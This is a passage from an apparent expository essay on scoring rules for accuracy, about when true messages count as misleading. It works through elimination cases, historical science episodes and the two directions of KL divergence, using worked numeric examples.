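When the truth is the benchmark, strictly proper rules can disagree only if there are at least three options. Some of these disagreements are about true statements that only rule out a false option, which Lewis and Fallis call *elimination cases*. The listener's credence in the false option drops to zero, and the credences in the remaining options keep the same ratios to each other. The peek under the empty cup was an elimination case that lowered inaccuracy on all three standard rules, but other elimination cases raise inaccuracy on the Brier rule.

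### Tom, Dick and Harry

Suppose Tom committed the murder, but the detective thinks that Dick and Harry are each three times as likely as Tom to have done it. The detective's credences in Tom, Dick and Harry are (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). The detective then learns that Harry was abroad, which doesn't favor Tom over Dick or Dick over Tom. Conditionalizing on this moves the credences to (1/4, 3/4, 0).

| Credences | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
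|---|---|---|---|
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) | 1.10 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.68 |

The truth about Harry has misled the detective under the Brier rule, but it has made the detective's beliefs more accurate under the other two rules.

The part of the Brier score that comes from Tom improves from 0.73 to 0.56, but the part that comes from the innocent men gets worse, rising from 0.37 to 0.56. The total credence in innocent men has dropped from 6/7 to 3/4, but all of it is now on Dick, and squaring makes one large error cost more than two smaller errors that add up to the same amount. If a listener spreads a total false credence of $F$ evenly over $n$ options, the Brier inaccuracy is

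$$F^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Ruling out Harry cuts $F^2$ by 23% but raises the bracket by a third, from 1.5 to 2, so Brier inaccuracy rises slightly. This happens only when the detective starts with a low credence in the truth. If the detective suspects Dick and Harry equally, ruling out Harry raises Brier inaccuracy only if the credence in Tom starts below about 0.155.

An elimination case never counts as misleading under the logarithmic rule, because the credence in the true option always goes up. It never does under the spherical rule either, because elimination removes one false credence and leaves the ratios of the others to the true one unchanged.

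Lewis and Fallis extend the example to any number of suspects. Each false option is three times as probable as the true one, and the evidence rules out the false options one at a time. With $n$ of them left, $F$ is $3n/(3n+1)$, and the Brier inaccuracy is

$$\frac{9n(n+1)}{(3n+1)^2}.$$

| False options left | Credence in the truth | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 3.43 |
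| 5 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who correctly rules out nine of the ten false options has nearly eight times as much credence in the truth as at the start, but a worse Brier score. The score improves only when the investigator rules out the last false option.

One possible fix is to require inquirers to start with equal credences, since eliminating a false option then always lowers Brier inaccuracy. Lewis and Fallis reply that an unlucky piece of early evidence could lower the credence in the truth, so that later eliminations would again increase inaccuracy.

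### Each rule can be the odd one out

The Brier rule isn't always the one that disagrees with the other two. Suppose option 1 is true and a message moves the listener from (0.4, 0.59, 0.01) to (0.38, 0.31, 0.31). This message misleads on the logarithmic rule and on neither of the others. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, gives a case in which the spherical rule stands alone. The changes in inaccuracy are:

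| Change of credences, option 1 true | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | +0.023 | −0.560 | −0.087 |
| (0.4, 0.59, 0.01) to (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) | −0.132 | +0.051 | −0.094 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) | −0.015 | −0.069 | +0.004 |

In the second row, the logarithmic score worsens because it depends only on the credence in the true option, which drops from 0.40 to 0.38. The other two scores improve because the listener no longer has a credence of 0.59 in a single false option. In the third row, the credence in option 2 grows by a larger proportion than the credence in the true option, and under the spherical rule this slightly outweighs the benefit of ruling out option 3.

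Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether it matters how a listener divides credence among the false options. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues that it shouldn't. Suppose someone tosses a coin that may be biased and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die that may also be biased. Amy and Beatrice both have a credence of 0.7 in heads. Amy thinks the die would land six one time in three, so her credences in heads, "tails and six" and "tails and not six" are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Beatrice thinks it would land six half the time, so hers are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

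The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier inaccuracy is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy has done worse, even though they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Amy can fairly complain that she was penalized for an untested opinion about the die.

Miriam Schoenfield sided with McCutcheon in a 2015 blog post with Brian Knab, but Schoenfield's *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2022) gives a practical reason to care about how credence is spread over false propositions. Suppose a person will have to bet on some of these propositions, at odds equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a credence of $x$ in one of them, the average loss is $x^2/2$. The average loss is therefore 0.18 for a credence of 0.6 in a single falsehood, but 0.09 in total for a credence of 0.3 in each of two.

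These arguments are compatible because McCutcheon's is about what the outcome shows, while Schoenfield's is about how much someone would have lost by relying on the credences. Amy would lose slightly more than Beatrice on average if both had to bet on all three outcomes before the toss. The detective's average loss from one such bet on each suspect is half the Brier score, and the news about Harry raises that score from 0.551 to 0.563. The Brier verdict therefore has a clear practical meaning, but only for someone who expects to bet on each suspect separately, at uniformly distributed odds.

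### Simple and summed rules

The rules so far grade a set of credences as a whole. Another method treats each option as a separate true-or-false question, grades each credence by itself and adds up the results. Philosophers need rules of this kind to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. The simple logarithmic rule can't support that argument, because someone who is certain that Tom did it, that Dick did it and that Harry did it has a credence of 1 in the true option and so gets a perfect score.

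If option $i$ is true, the summed logarithmic rule is

$$I_i(b) = -\ln b_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\ln(1-b_j).$$

The summed spherical rule likewise applies the two-option spherical rule to each question. The Brier rule is already a sum over the options, so on a partition its two versions are identical. The two versions of the other rules can give opposite verdicts:

| Rule | (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) |
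|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.10 to 1.13 | 1.28 to 1.47 |
| Simple logarithmic | 1.95 to 1.39 | 2.56 to 1.95 |
| Summed logarithmic | 3.07 to 2.77 | 3.80 to 3.89 |
| Simple spherical | 0.77 to 0.68 | 0.88 to 0.84 |
| Summed spherical | 1.24 to 1.37 | 1.40 to 1.67 |

The summed spherical rule counts the original message about Harry as misleading. The summed logarithmic rule doesn't, but Lewis and Fallis found that it does if the detective starts out six times as suspicious of each innocent man as of Tom. On the simple rule, the credence in Dick has no direct effect on the score. The summed rule scores "Did Dick do it?" as a separate question, and after the message, a credence of 6/7 in the wrong answer adds 1.95. Before the message, the questions about Dick and Harry together added only 1.24. This increase of 0.71 is larger than the improvement of 0.62 on the question about Tom.

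Naming the logarithmic score therefore does not fully specify a measure, because two evaluators could both apply it to the same listener and message and disagree about whether the message misled.

### Why symmetric sums always fail

Lewis and Fallis prove that this problem affects a whole class of summed rules. Let $s(1,x)$ be the inaccuracy of a credence of $x$ in a true proposition, and $s(0,x)$ the inaccuracy of the same credence in a false one. Suppose that a rule adds up these scores over the options, that $s$ is finite and continuous, and that the rule is strictly proper for each proposition. Suppose also that it is symmetric, so that a credence of 0.9 in a truth is exactly as good as a credence of 0.1 in a falsehood:

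$$s(1,x) = s(0,1-x).$$

Take someone with a credence of 1/2 in a proposition. By strict propriety, they expect a better score from 1/2 than from 1:

$$\tfrac12 s(1,\tfrac12)+\tfrac12 s(0,\tfrac12) \;<\; \tfrac12 s(1,1)+\tfrac12 s(0,1).$$

By symmetry, $s(1,\tfrac12)$ equals $s(0,\tfrac12)$, and $s(1,1)$ equals $s(0,0)$. Multiplying by 2 gives

$$2\,s(0,\tfrac12) \;<\; s(0,0)+s(0,1).$$

A credence of 1/2 in each of two falsehoods is more accurate than certainty in one and no credence in the other. So if Tom did it, moving from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) raises inaccuracy.

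This isn't yet the kind of case the proof needs, because the truth starts with no credence at all. So give Tom a small weight $\delta$ against a weight of 1 for each of the others. Ruling out Harry now moves the credences from

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{2+\delta},\frac{1}{2+\delta},\frac{1}{2+\delta}\right) \quad\text{to}\quad \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta},\frac{1}{1+\delta},0\right).$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, these approach (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0). Since the rule is continuous, inaccuracy still rises when $\delta$ is small enough. The rule therefore counts the message as misleading even though it raises the credence in Tom and rules out Harry.

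This version of the proof does not cover the summed logarithmic rule, because its scores can be infinite, but the example with credences of (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) shows that this rule fails too. The simple logarithmic and spherical rules avoid this failure because they are not sums of this kind.

Symmetry is essential to the argument. Lewis and Fallis leave open whether an asymmetric sum could escape and say they know of none. In fact there is one, at least on a partition:

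$$s(1,x) = x-1-\ln x, \qquad s(0,x)=x.$$

Someone with credence $p$ expects a score of $x - p - p\ln x$ under this rule. This is smallest only at $x=p$, so the rule is strictly proper. When the credences over a partition add up to 1, their scores add up to $-\ln b_i$, which is the simple logarithmic rule, so no elimination case can count as misleading.

The asymmetric rule only partly avoids the problem. The argument that credences should obey all the laws of probability also requires scoring compound propositions such as "Tom or Harry did it". If we apply the asymmetric rule to every proposition that can be built from the three suspects, the total equals the summed logarithmic score, and the problem returns. The rule's asymmetry is also hard to justify in a measure of accuracy, since the penalty is 1 for certainty in a falsehood but infinite for certainty that a truth is false.

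### Cases from the history of science

None of this shows that a good measure must count every elimination of a false option as an improvement. The main argument for that requirement is that scientists rarely rule out every false alternative to a true hypothesis. If ruling out only some of them doesn't count as progress, much successful science doesn't either.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) discuss a real example in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. In 1887, Michelson and Morley measured the speed of light in two perpendicular directions and found no difference. Physicists took this to rule out a stationary ether through which the Earth moves. Two hypotheses remained open, that the Earth drags the ether along with it and that there is no ether. The second is true but would have seemed far-fetched at the time. The paper assumes that, before the experiment, a well-informed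 physicist had a credence of 0.04 in no ether and 0.48 in each of the other hypotheses. The experiment doubles the credence in the truth but raises Brier inaccuracy from 1.38 to 1.69.

The table lists the options in the order true, false but not ruled out, and ruled out. The credences are in the same order.

| Episode | Options | Credences before | Credences after | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey on the liver | digestion; emotions; making blood | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.67 to 0.50 |
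| Michelson and Morley | no ether; dragged ether; stationary ether | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) | (0.08, 0.92, 0) | 1.38 to 1.69 |
| Foucault on light | photons; waves; Newton's particles | (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | 1.54 to 1.81 |
| Semmelweis on childbed fever | microbes; matter from corpses; bad air | (0.01, 0.19, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | 1.66 to 1.81 |
| Causes of autism | environmental, but not the MMR vaccine; purely genetic; MMR vaccine | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | (0.47, 0.53, 0) | 0.555 to 0.562 |

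Only Harvey's experiment counts as progress on the Brier rule. All five do on the simple logarithmic and spherical rules.

The credences attributed to physicists in 1887 are the philosophers' own estimates, but the result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Lewis and colleagues map all the possible starting credences for three options and find that those that cause the problem fill a large, connected region. The autism case shows that the truth doesn't have to start out unlikely. If the eliminated option had almost no credence, Brier inaccuracy goes up whenever the remaining false option seems more likely than the truth, because that option gets the larger share of the freed credence.

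Ruling out a false option can worsen the Brier score even when the listener doesn't end up nearly certain of a falsehood. In an eleven-option example from the same paper, the truth starts with probability 0.095, nine false options with 0.1 each, and the last with 0.005. Ruling out the last option raises the Brier score from 0.90905 to 0.90907, although no false option ends up much above 0.1.

These cases show that the Brier rule conflicts with a common judgment about scientific progress, but they are weaker evidence that the judgment is about accuracy. We know that the ether theories would soon be abandoned, so it is easy to give the 1887 experiment credit for what came later. Lewis and colleagues answer that their examples involve progress within the episode itself. They contrast these examples with a 1748 experiment in which Needham and Buffon boiled gravy in sealed containers, later saw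 what they took to be living microorganisms, and concluded that life can arise spontaneously. That experiment led to useful research, but it eliminated nothing false and did not raise anyone's credence in the truth. The contrast is fair, but the physicist's credence in a dragged ether still rose from 0.48 to 0.92, and the rules differ on whether a four-point gain in credence in the truth makes up for that.

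### Bad luck and bad priors

A defender of the Brier rule can say that the detective was unlucky. Before finding out whether Harry did it, the detective expects the answer to reduce Brier inaccuracy from 0.61 to 0.21. Most of that expected benefit comes from the possibilities that Dick or Harry is guilty. Because Tom did it, the answer increased inaccuracy instead, but on this view asking was still the right decision.

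This is a good defence of the detective, but it doesn't settle whether the news misled, which depends on the actual change in accuracy, not the expected one. Lewis and Fallis also deny that this is ordinary bad luck, like seeing a fair coin land heads five times. Five heads are possible whatever the coin is like, and they favour one wrong answer over the right one, whereas Harry's alibi rules him out without favouring Dick over Tom.

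They credit Joyce with suggesting instead that the detective's inaccurate prior makes the shift go in the wrong direction. If the detective had suspected Tom more, the same alibi would have lowered Brier inaccuracy. That is true, but it only describes how the Brier rule produces its result. With the same prior and alibi, the detective's score improves under the simple logarithmic and spherical rules, so the objection fails without an independent reason to think the Brier rule measures the direction correctly.

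### Closeness to the truth

A more successful objection, in Dunn's (2018) *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, starts from the fact that some false options are closer to the truth than others. Suppose claims A, B and C are all true. A listener has a credence of 0.8 that B and C are true and A is false, and 0.19 that only A is true. The listener divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other three combinations in which A is true. The listener's credences in A, B and C are therefore about 0.20, 0.81 and 0.81.

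The listener then learns that A is true, which rules out the combination they thought most likely. Their credence that only A is true rises to 0.95, and their credences in the three claims become 1, 0.03 and 0.03. They were nearly right about two claims and are now right about only one. Under the simple logarithmic rule, applied to the eight combinations, this is an improvement because the credence in the fully correct combination rises from 0.003 to 0.017.

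Lewis and Fallis accept that closeness to the truth can outweigh accuracy here. They limit their principle to accuracy, and point out that "Dick did it" is no closer to the truth than "Harry did it". So Dunn's example shows that ruling out a falsehood doesn't always leave the listener better informed, but it doesn't apply to the case of Tom, Dick and Harry.

Applied to the eight combinations, the Brier rule gives the verdict Dunn wants, but this doesn't vindicate the rule, because the Brier figures would have been the same if C had been false and the other two claims true. In that case, the listener's credences in the three correct answers would have gone from 0.20 to 1, from 0.81 to 0.03, and from 0.19 to 0.97, which Dunn considers an improvement.

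Dunn and Schoenfield therefore both recommend grading each claim separately and giving more weight to the claims that matter most. The philosopher Graham Oddie showed that if every compound proposition counts equally, each false combination agrees with the truth on the same number of propositions. Without the weights, then, the score would not reflect how close a false combination is to the truth.

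But someone has to choose the weights. In another of Dunn's examples, it will be both rainy and windy tonight. A forecaster has a credence of 0.1 in that and 0.3 in each of "only rain", "only wind" and "neither". She then learns that "neither" is false. Her credences in rain and in wind both rise from 0.4 to 0.57, but her credence that there will be both or neither falls from 0.4 to 0.14. The message helps her decide whether to take an umbrella but misleads her about whether rain and wind go together. All strictly proper rules agree on each of these two-option questions, so whether the message counts as misleading depends on which question is asked.

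Weighting helps with only some of the historical cases. Semmelweis showed that hand-washing prevents childbed fever. If the two claims that count are that hands transmit the disease and that microbes cause it, his evidence corrects people's credence in the first without changing their credence in the second. Lewis and colleagues calculate that the weighted Brier score then falls from 3.26 to 1.96. In Foucault's case, the score still rises, from 1.31 to 1.90. Newton's theory was right that light comes in discrete units and Huygens's that it behaves like a wave, so shifting credence from one theory to the other brings nobody closer to the truth. The Michelson-Morley case doesn't have two separate claims to weight, because the question of whether the Earth drags the ether arises only if there is an ether.

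### How bad is a concentrated error?

Dunn also defends the Brier verdict in cases where closeness plays no role. Credences should be high in truths and low in falsehoods. Someone who is certain of one falsehood fails completely at both. Someone who divides the same credence among several falsehoods still gives the truth no credence, but does better on falsehoods because no single one gets much credence. Too much confidence in one falsehood can therefore outweigh a small gain in credence in the truth.

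Lewis and Fallis accept that concentration can do harm. They would agree that accuracy had fallen if the detective's credences went from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0). They object to the weight that the Brier rule gives to this harm, and they support their objection with an example in which the listener also gets closer to the truth. Of claims A, B and C, only A is true. The listener is certain of A and has a credence of 1/2 that only A and B are true, 1/6 that only A and C are, 1/6 that all three are and 1/6 that only A is. The listener then learns that C is false.

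The statement rules out two false combinations, including the one furthest from the truth, and raises the credence in the correct one from 1/6 to 1/4. The Brier score for the combinations still worsens, from 1 to 1.125, and so does the score when the three claims are graded separately, from 0.556 to 0.563.

The sharpest disagreement is about a listener who gives the truth no credence. Lewis and Fallis hold that moving from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) must be neutral, because it lies on the boundary between harmless eliminations and harmful concentrations. They admit that part of this is unintuitive but see no way around it. Dunn holds that the move clearly makes the listener less accurate. Anyone who agrees with Dunn, and who thinks that tiny changes in credence can't cause jumps in accuracy, must also accept that some eliminations make a listener less accurate. The impossibility proof relies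 on the same step.

The objection from concentrated error defends the Brier rule's result for Tom, Dick and Harry by showing that it can reflect a considered view about accuracy rather than a mistake. But it doesn't establish that the result is correct, because it leaves open how much concentration is too much. A move from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) counts as misleading under the Brier rule but not under the summed logarithmic rule. A move from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.75, 0) counts as misleading under both. Dunn calls exactly where to draw the line a subtle matter and doesn't choose between the rules.

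### Points or proportions

Park questions the assumption that ruling out Harry is neutral between Tom and Dick. The credences in Tom and Dick both rise by 75%, but Tom gains 11 percentage points and Dick gains 32, so by that measure the change favours Dick. Park proposes a principle based on differences instead of ratios: if the credence in the truth rises by at least as many points as the credence in any false option, accuracy should not fall. The Brier rule and both logarithmic rules satisfy this principle, but both spherical rules violate it. For example, when credences move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the truth and option 2 each gain five points, but spherical inaccuracy rises.

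Park argues that ratios lead to odd results when one option is much more specific than another. Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled deck, and you have a ticket in a lottery that takes place only if the card is a heart. The options are "heart and you win", "heart and you lose", "diamond" and "black", and in fact the card is a heart and you win. You then learn that the card isn't black. This doubles your credence in each of the other three options, so by the ratio standard the evidence is neutral between them, however unlikely you were to win. Park thinks the evidence supports a detailed claim such as "heart and you win" less than it supports "diamond".

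Under the Brier rule, learning that the card isn't black raises your inaccuracy from 1.37 to 1.49 if your chance of winning was 1 in 100, but lowers it from 1.09 to 0.88 if your chance was 1 in 2. The effect switches from raising inaccuracy to lowering it at a chance of about 15%.

The example shows that the ratio standard needs a defence, but it doesn't show that measuring in points is better. A listener who conditionalizes multiplies every surviving credence by the same factor, so the unequal gains in points come entirely from the listener's prior credences. It is hard to see why learning the colour of a card should mislead you just because your ticket was unlikely to win. Park's objection therefore weakens the claim that the Brier rule is obviously wrong, but doesn't give much reason to think it is right.

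Park also identifies elimination cases in which the choice of rule can't matter. If the listener had equal credences in the surviving options beforehand, every strictly proper rule that treats the options alike counts the elimination as an improvement. The message leaves the listener's credence spread evenly over the survivors, so the prior gets the same score whichever survivor is true, and so does the posterior. The actual scores therefore equal the scores the listener now expects, and the listener expects the posterior to be more accurate than the prior because the rule is strictly proper. This result covers Harvey's experiment and the peek under the cup, but not the detective who suspects Dick more than Tom.

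## Which direction of Kullback-Leibler divergence to use

Choosing the logarithmic rule still leaves a decision to make, because the order of the two distributions matters in its divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. Swapping them can reverse the verdict on a message. Researchers also apply the formula to a listener's credences before and after a message, which answers another question altogether. "The KL divergence" in a paper about communication can therefore be any of these quantities:

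| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| KL(benchmark, listener), here *benchmark-first* KL | How much more inaccurate the listener is than the benchmark, on average, if the benchmark is right |
| KL(listener, benchmark), here *listener-first* KL | How much more inaccurate the benchmark is than the listener, on average, if the listener is right |
| KL(posterior, prior) | How much more inaccurate the listener's old credences are than the new ones, on average, if the new ones are right |

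*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a paper about why people say things like "around 4", shows how this choice arises. Suppose a speaker has credences of (0.9, 0.1) in two options and a listener has (0.5, 0.5). If the first option is true, the listener's logarithmic inaccuracy exceeds the speaker's by 0.59. If the second is true, the speaker's exceeds the listener's by 1.61. The average difference depends on whose probabilities are used. Under the speaker's probabilities, the listener's inaccuracy is higher by 0.37 on average, which is the benchmark-first KL. Under the listener's probabilities, the speaker's inaccuracy is higher by 0.51 on average, which is the listener-first KL. The paper uses the speaker's probabilities because the speaker has made an observation that the listener has not.

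### How far beliefs moved

Skyrms measures the quantity of information in a signal by KL(posterior, prior), which depends on how far the listener's beliefs move but not on whether they move towards the truth. Suppose a listener starts with credences of (0.5, 0.5) in two options. A message that moves them to (0.9, 0.1) and one that moves them to (0.1, 0.9) both carry 0.37 units of information. If the first option is true, the first message cuts the listener's logarithmic inaccuracy from 0.69 to 0.11, and the second raises it to 2.30.

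In a 2008 draft of *Signals*, Skyrms makes a similar point about signalling games. The signals can carry as much information as possible about both the state and the receiver's act even when the receiver always does the wrong thing. Skyrms says that such signals have not successfully transmitted information, or perhaps that they have transmitted misinformation.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which models how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, proposes measuring the usefulness of an utterance by the KL divergence between the hearer's prior and posterior. This makes sense if speakers are cooperative and well informed, but otherwise a convincing lie can score as high as a convincing truth.

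The quantity of information in a message can differ from the gain in accuracy, but the two are easily confused because they are equal in elimination cases. When the detective learns that Harry was abroad, the credences in Tom and Dick both grow by a factor of 7/4, so KL(posterior, prior) is ln(7/4), or 0.56, and the detective's logarithmic inaccuracy falls by the same amount. But when the first *Photuris* mimic flashes, the male firefly becomes certain that a mate is present. The flash carries 1.10 units of information by Skyrms's measure, as it would if a mate had sent it, even though the male now has no credence in the truth.

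### When the truth is the benchmark

If the benchmark is certainty of the true option, only that option's term is left in the benchmark-first KL, which becomes the logarithmic rule. Fallis and Lewis mention this equivalence in a footnote, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) relies on it. Rational Speech Act models describe mathematically how speakers choose words by predicting what a listener will believe. In these models, an uncertain speaker tries to keep the benchmark-first KL low, and a speaker who knows the truth tries to raise the listener's credence in it.

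Here the listener-first KL is infinite whenever the listener has any credence in a false option, because each false option with credence $q_j > 0$ contributes an infinite term $q_j \ln(q_j/0)$. A listener with a credence of 0.999 in the truth therefore gets the same value as one with a credence of 0.001. For most messages, the value is infinite both before and after the message, so the change is undefined and can't be used to classify the message as misleading or not.

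### A mechanic and a customer

Both directions give finite values when the speaker is uncertain about every option. Under both, any move straight towards the speaker's credences is an improvement. Other moves can be an improvement under one direction and a worsening under the other.

Suppose a car won't start. The mechanic thinks the battery and the starter motor are equally likely to be at fault and has almost ruled out the fuel pump, with credences of (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001). The customer suspects the battery and has credences of (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The mechanic could send either of two messages. Message A, "It's almost certainly the battery," would leave the customer at (0.949, 0.05, 0.001). Message B, "It could be the battery or the starter, and I suppose it might be the pump," would leave the customer at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

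| Customer's credences | Benchmark-first KL | Listener-first KL | Brier divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), before | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| (0.949, 0.05, 0.001), after A | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), after B | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Judged by the benchmark-first KL, A misleads the customer and B does not. Judged by the listener-first KL, B misleads and A does not.

Message A leads the customer to dismiss the starter motor, which the mechanic thinks is as likely as not to be the problem. The benchmark-first KL multiplies the logarithm of that error by the mechanic's credence of 0.4995, so the starter contributes 1.15 to the total. In the listener-first KL, the multiplier is the customer's credence, which is now only 0.05. The listener-first KL therefore gives less weight to a possibility the more completely a message leads the listener to dismiss it.

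Message B has the opposite fault. It leaves the customer with a credence of 0.2 in the fuel pump, 200 times the mechanic's. In the listener-first KL, the pump contributes 0.2 times the logarithm of 200, or 1.06. The benchmark-first KL also increases, because any credence the customer gives to the pump is missing from the battery and the starter. That 20% shortfall adds about 0.22, nearly all of B's total. But this increase depends on how much credence the customer has misplaced, and hardly at all on how firmly the mechanic has ruled out the pump.

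Machine-learning researchers call the two directions *forward* and *reverse* KL, and the same contrast arises when they fit a simple distribution to a complicated one. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) calls forward KL, which puts the target distribution first, "zero avoiding", because the fitted distribution must give some probability to everything the target allows. Reverse KL pushes the fitted distribution towards zero wherever the target is zero. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) adds that forward KL gives a much smaller penalty than reverse KL when the fitted distribution puts probability on things that the target makes very unlikely.

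That leniency matters for ordinary vague speech. In an example from *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, a speaker describes a number from 0 to 8. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 8 and has a credence of 0.64 in 4, 0.16 in each of 3 and 5, and 0.01 in each of the others. "Between 1 and 7" covers exactly the values the speaker considers possible, but leaves the listener with equal credences in all seven. "Around 4" leaves the listener with a credence of 0.2 in 4 and less in the numbers further away, but still 0.04 in each of 0 and 8.

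The benchmark-first KL is 0.65 for "around 4" and 0.89 for "between 1 and 7", so it favors the vaguer message, "around 4". The listener-first KL is 1.27 for "between 1 and 7" but infinite for "around 4", because the listener still considers two values possible that the speaker has excluded. It seems wrong to treat this as an infinite failure when "around 4" conveys more of what the speaker thinks. The Brier divergence also favors "around 4", at 0.23 compared with 0.32 for "between 1 and 7".

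The two directions can also disagree when there are only two options, if a message moves the listener's credence past the speaker's. For example, if the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.2 and the friend's moves from 0.40 to 0.05, the benchmark-first KL rises from 0.092 to 0.140, but the listener-first KL falls from 0.105 to 0.094.

### Silence

A message misleads only if it increases the distance from the benchmark, so silence that leaves the listener's credences unchanged does not mislead under either direction of KL. A mechanic who says nothing leaves the customer with a credence of 0.15 in the fuel pump. This keeps the listener-first KL at 0.81, because that direction is so sensitive to possibilities the speaker has ruled out, but the silence does not increase it. Silence can mislead only when it changes what the listener believes, as it would if the customer assumed that the mechanic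 would mention any expensive fault. Fallis and Lewis likewise accept that withholding information can mislead people but deny that it always does.

The answer changes if we use Sobel's baseline, which compares silence with what another message would have achieved. Suppose the mechanic could have said that it was almost certainly not the pump. This would have lowered the customer's credence in the pump to 0.001 and kept the ratio of the other two the same, giving credences of about (0.823, 0.176, 0.001). Compared with that message, silence leaves the benchmark-first KL higher by 0.16 and the listener-first KL higher by 0.58.

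If the mechanic were ever surer about the pump, and could have passed that certainty on, the gap in the listener-first KL would grow without limit, while the gap in the benchmark-first KL would stay at about 0.16. Combined with Sobel's baseline, listener-first KL therefore comes close to requiring speakers to volunteer everything they have ruled out, even possibilities the listener barely suspects. That could be a standard for candor, but it demands much more than a ban on misleading people.

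### What outcomes can reveal

The benchmark-first KL has the practical advantage that an evaluator can use outcomes to estimate how much a message changes it. This KL is an expected loss, so the change equals the average change in the listener's logarithmic inaccuracy.

A garage could therefore test message A without asking mechanics for their credences. Suppose it often tells customers like this one that the fault is almost certainly the battery, and records what the fault turns out to be. Each repair gives one change in logarithmic inaccuracy:

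| Actual fault | Customer's credence in it | Change in inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.7 to 0.949 | −0.30 |
| Starter motor | 0.15 to 0.05 | +1.10 |
| Fuel pump | 0.15 to 0.001 | +5.01 |

If the faults occur as often as the mechanic's credences imply, the average change approaches 0.40, the rise in the benchmark-first KL from 0.43 to 0.83. The garage could also average over thousands of different faults and customers, each with different probabilities that nobody ever learns. Ye and colleagues rely on this property to train their forecasting model, since they can score each forecast against what happened without observing the ideal forecast.

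This doesn't work for the listener-first KL. Any average of scores over outcomes has the form $\sum_i p_i s_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. The change in the listener-first KL instead depends on the probabilities through

$$-\sum_i (\text{posterior}_i - \text{prior}_i)\,\ln p_i.$$

The listener-first KL contains the logarithms of the probabilities, so no method of scoring individual outcomes will equal it on average. An evaluator would need the probabilities themselves, either from the speaker or from many repetitions of the same situation. Small errors in them would matter a great deal, since changing the mechanic's credence in the pump from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 0.46 to the listener-first KL after message B.

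*Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences* (2025) cites a more general theorem, that Bregman divergences are the only losses for which the best prediction of an uncertain quantity is always its expected value given the evidence. If we write an outcome as a list with 1 for the true option and 0 for the others, its expected value is the list of probabilities. The theorem requires the outcome to come first in the divergence. The KL divergence that Waghmare and Ziegel derive from the logarithmic score also has this order, although their general notation puts the forecast first.

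However, outcomes can't show whether the speaker was sincere. If the mechanic is wrong about how often starters fail, a sincere message could count as misleading when judged against the garage's records.

The benchmark-first KL can also give the wrong answer. The forum post *a criteron for deception* defines deception as a statement that the speaker expects to raise the KL divergence of the listener's beliefs from the speaker's, with the speaker's first. It shows that this normally amounts to expecting that the truth will surprise the listener more. The exception is a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist and expects the cardiologist to become confident of some specific diagnosis that the patient has no particular reason to believe. The patient therefore expects the divergence to rise, so the definition wrongly counts the description as deceptive.

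Suppose the patient and the cardiologist both start with credence 0.5 in each of two diagnoses, and the cardiologist will end up with credence 0.95 in whichever is correct. The patient then expects the KL divergence to rise from 0 to 0.83, which looks like deception. But the patient also expects the cardiologist's logarithmic inaccuracy to fall from 0.69 to 0.05.

The two measures give different results because the patient expects the cardiologist's conclusion to depend on the truth, while the KL calculation pairs each possible conclusion with both diagnoses, as if the cardiologist were guessing. The post's preferred definition, in terms of surprise, seems right because honestly describing symptoms to a doctor is not deceptive. Speakers who consult someone more expert should therefore ask how inaccurate they expect the listener to be, not how far apart their beliefs will end up.

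### Measures without a direction

The Brier divergence doesn't require a choice of direction, because the squared distance from the mechanic's credences to the customer's is the same as the squared distance back. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) reports that the only symmetric Bregman divergences are squared distances, including versions that stretch the space in some directions. The rule that graded guesses about the treasure by distance on a map is one of the stretched versions. Among the rules with symmetric divergences, only the Brier rule and its multiples treat all the options alike. The spherical divergence is not symmetric, because swapping the two sets of credences replaces the length of one vector with the length of the other.

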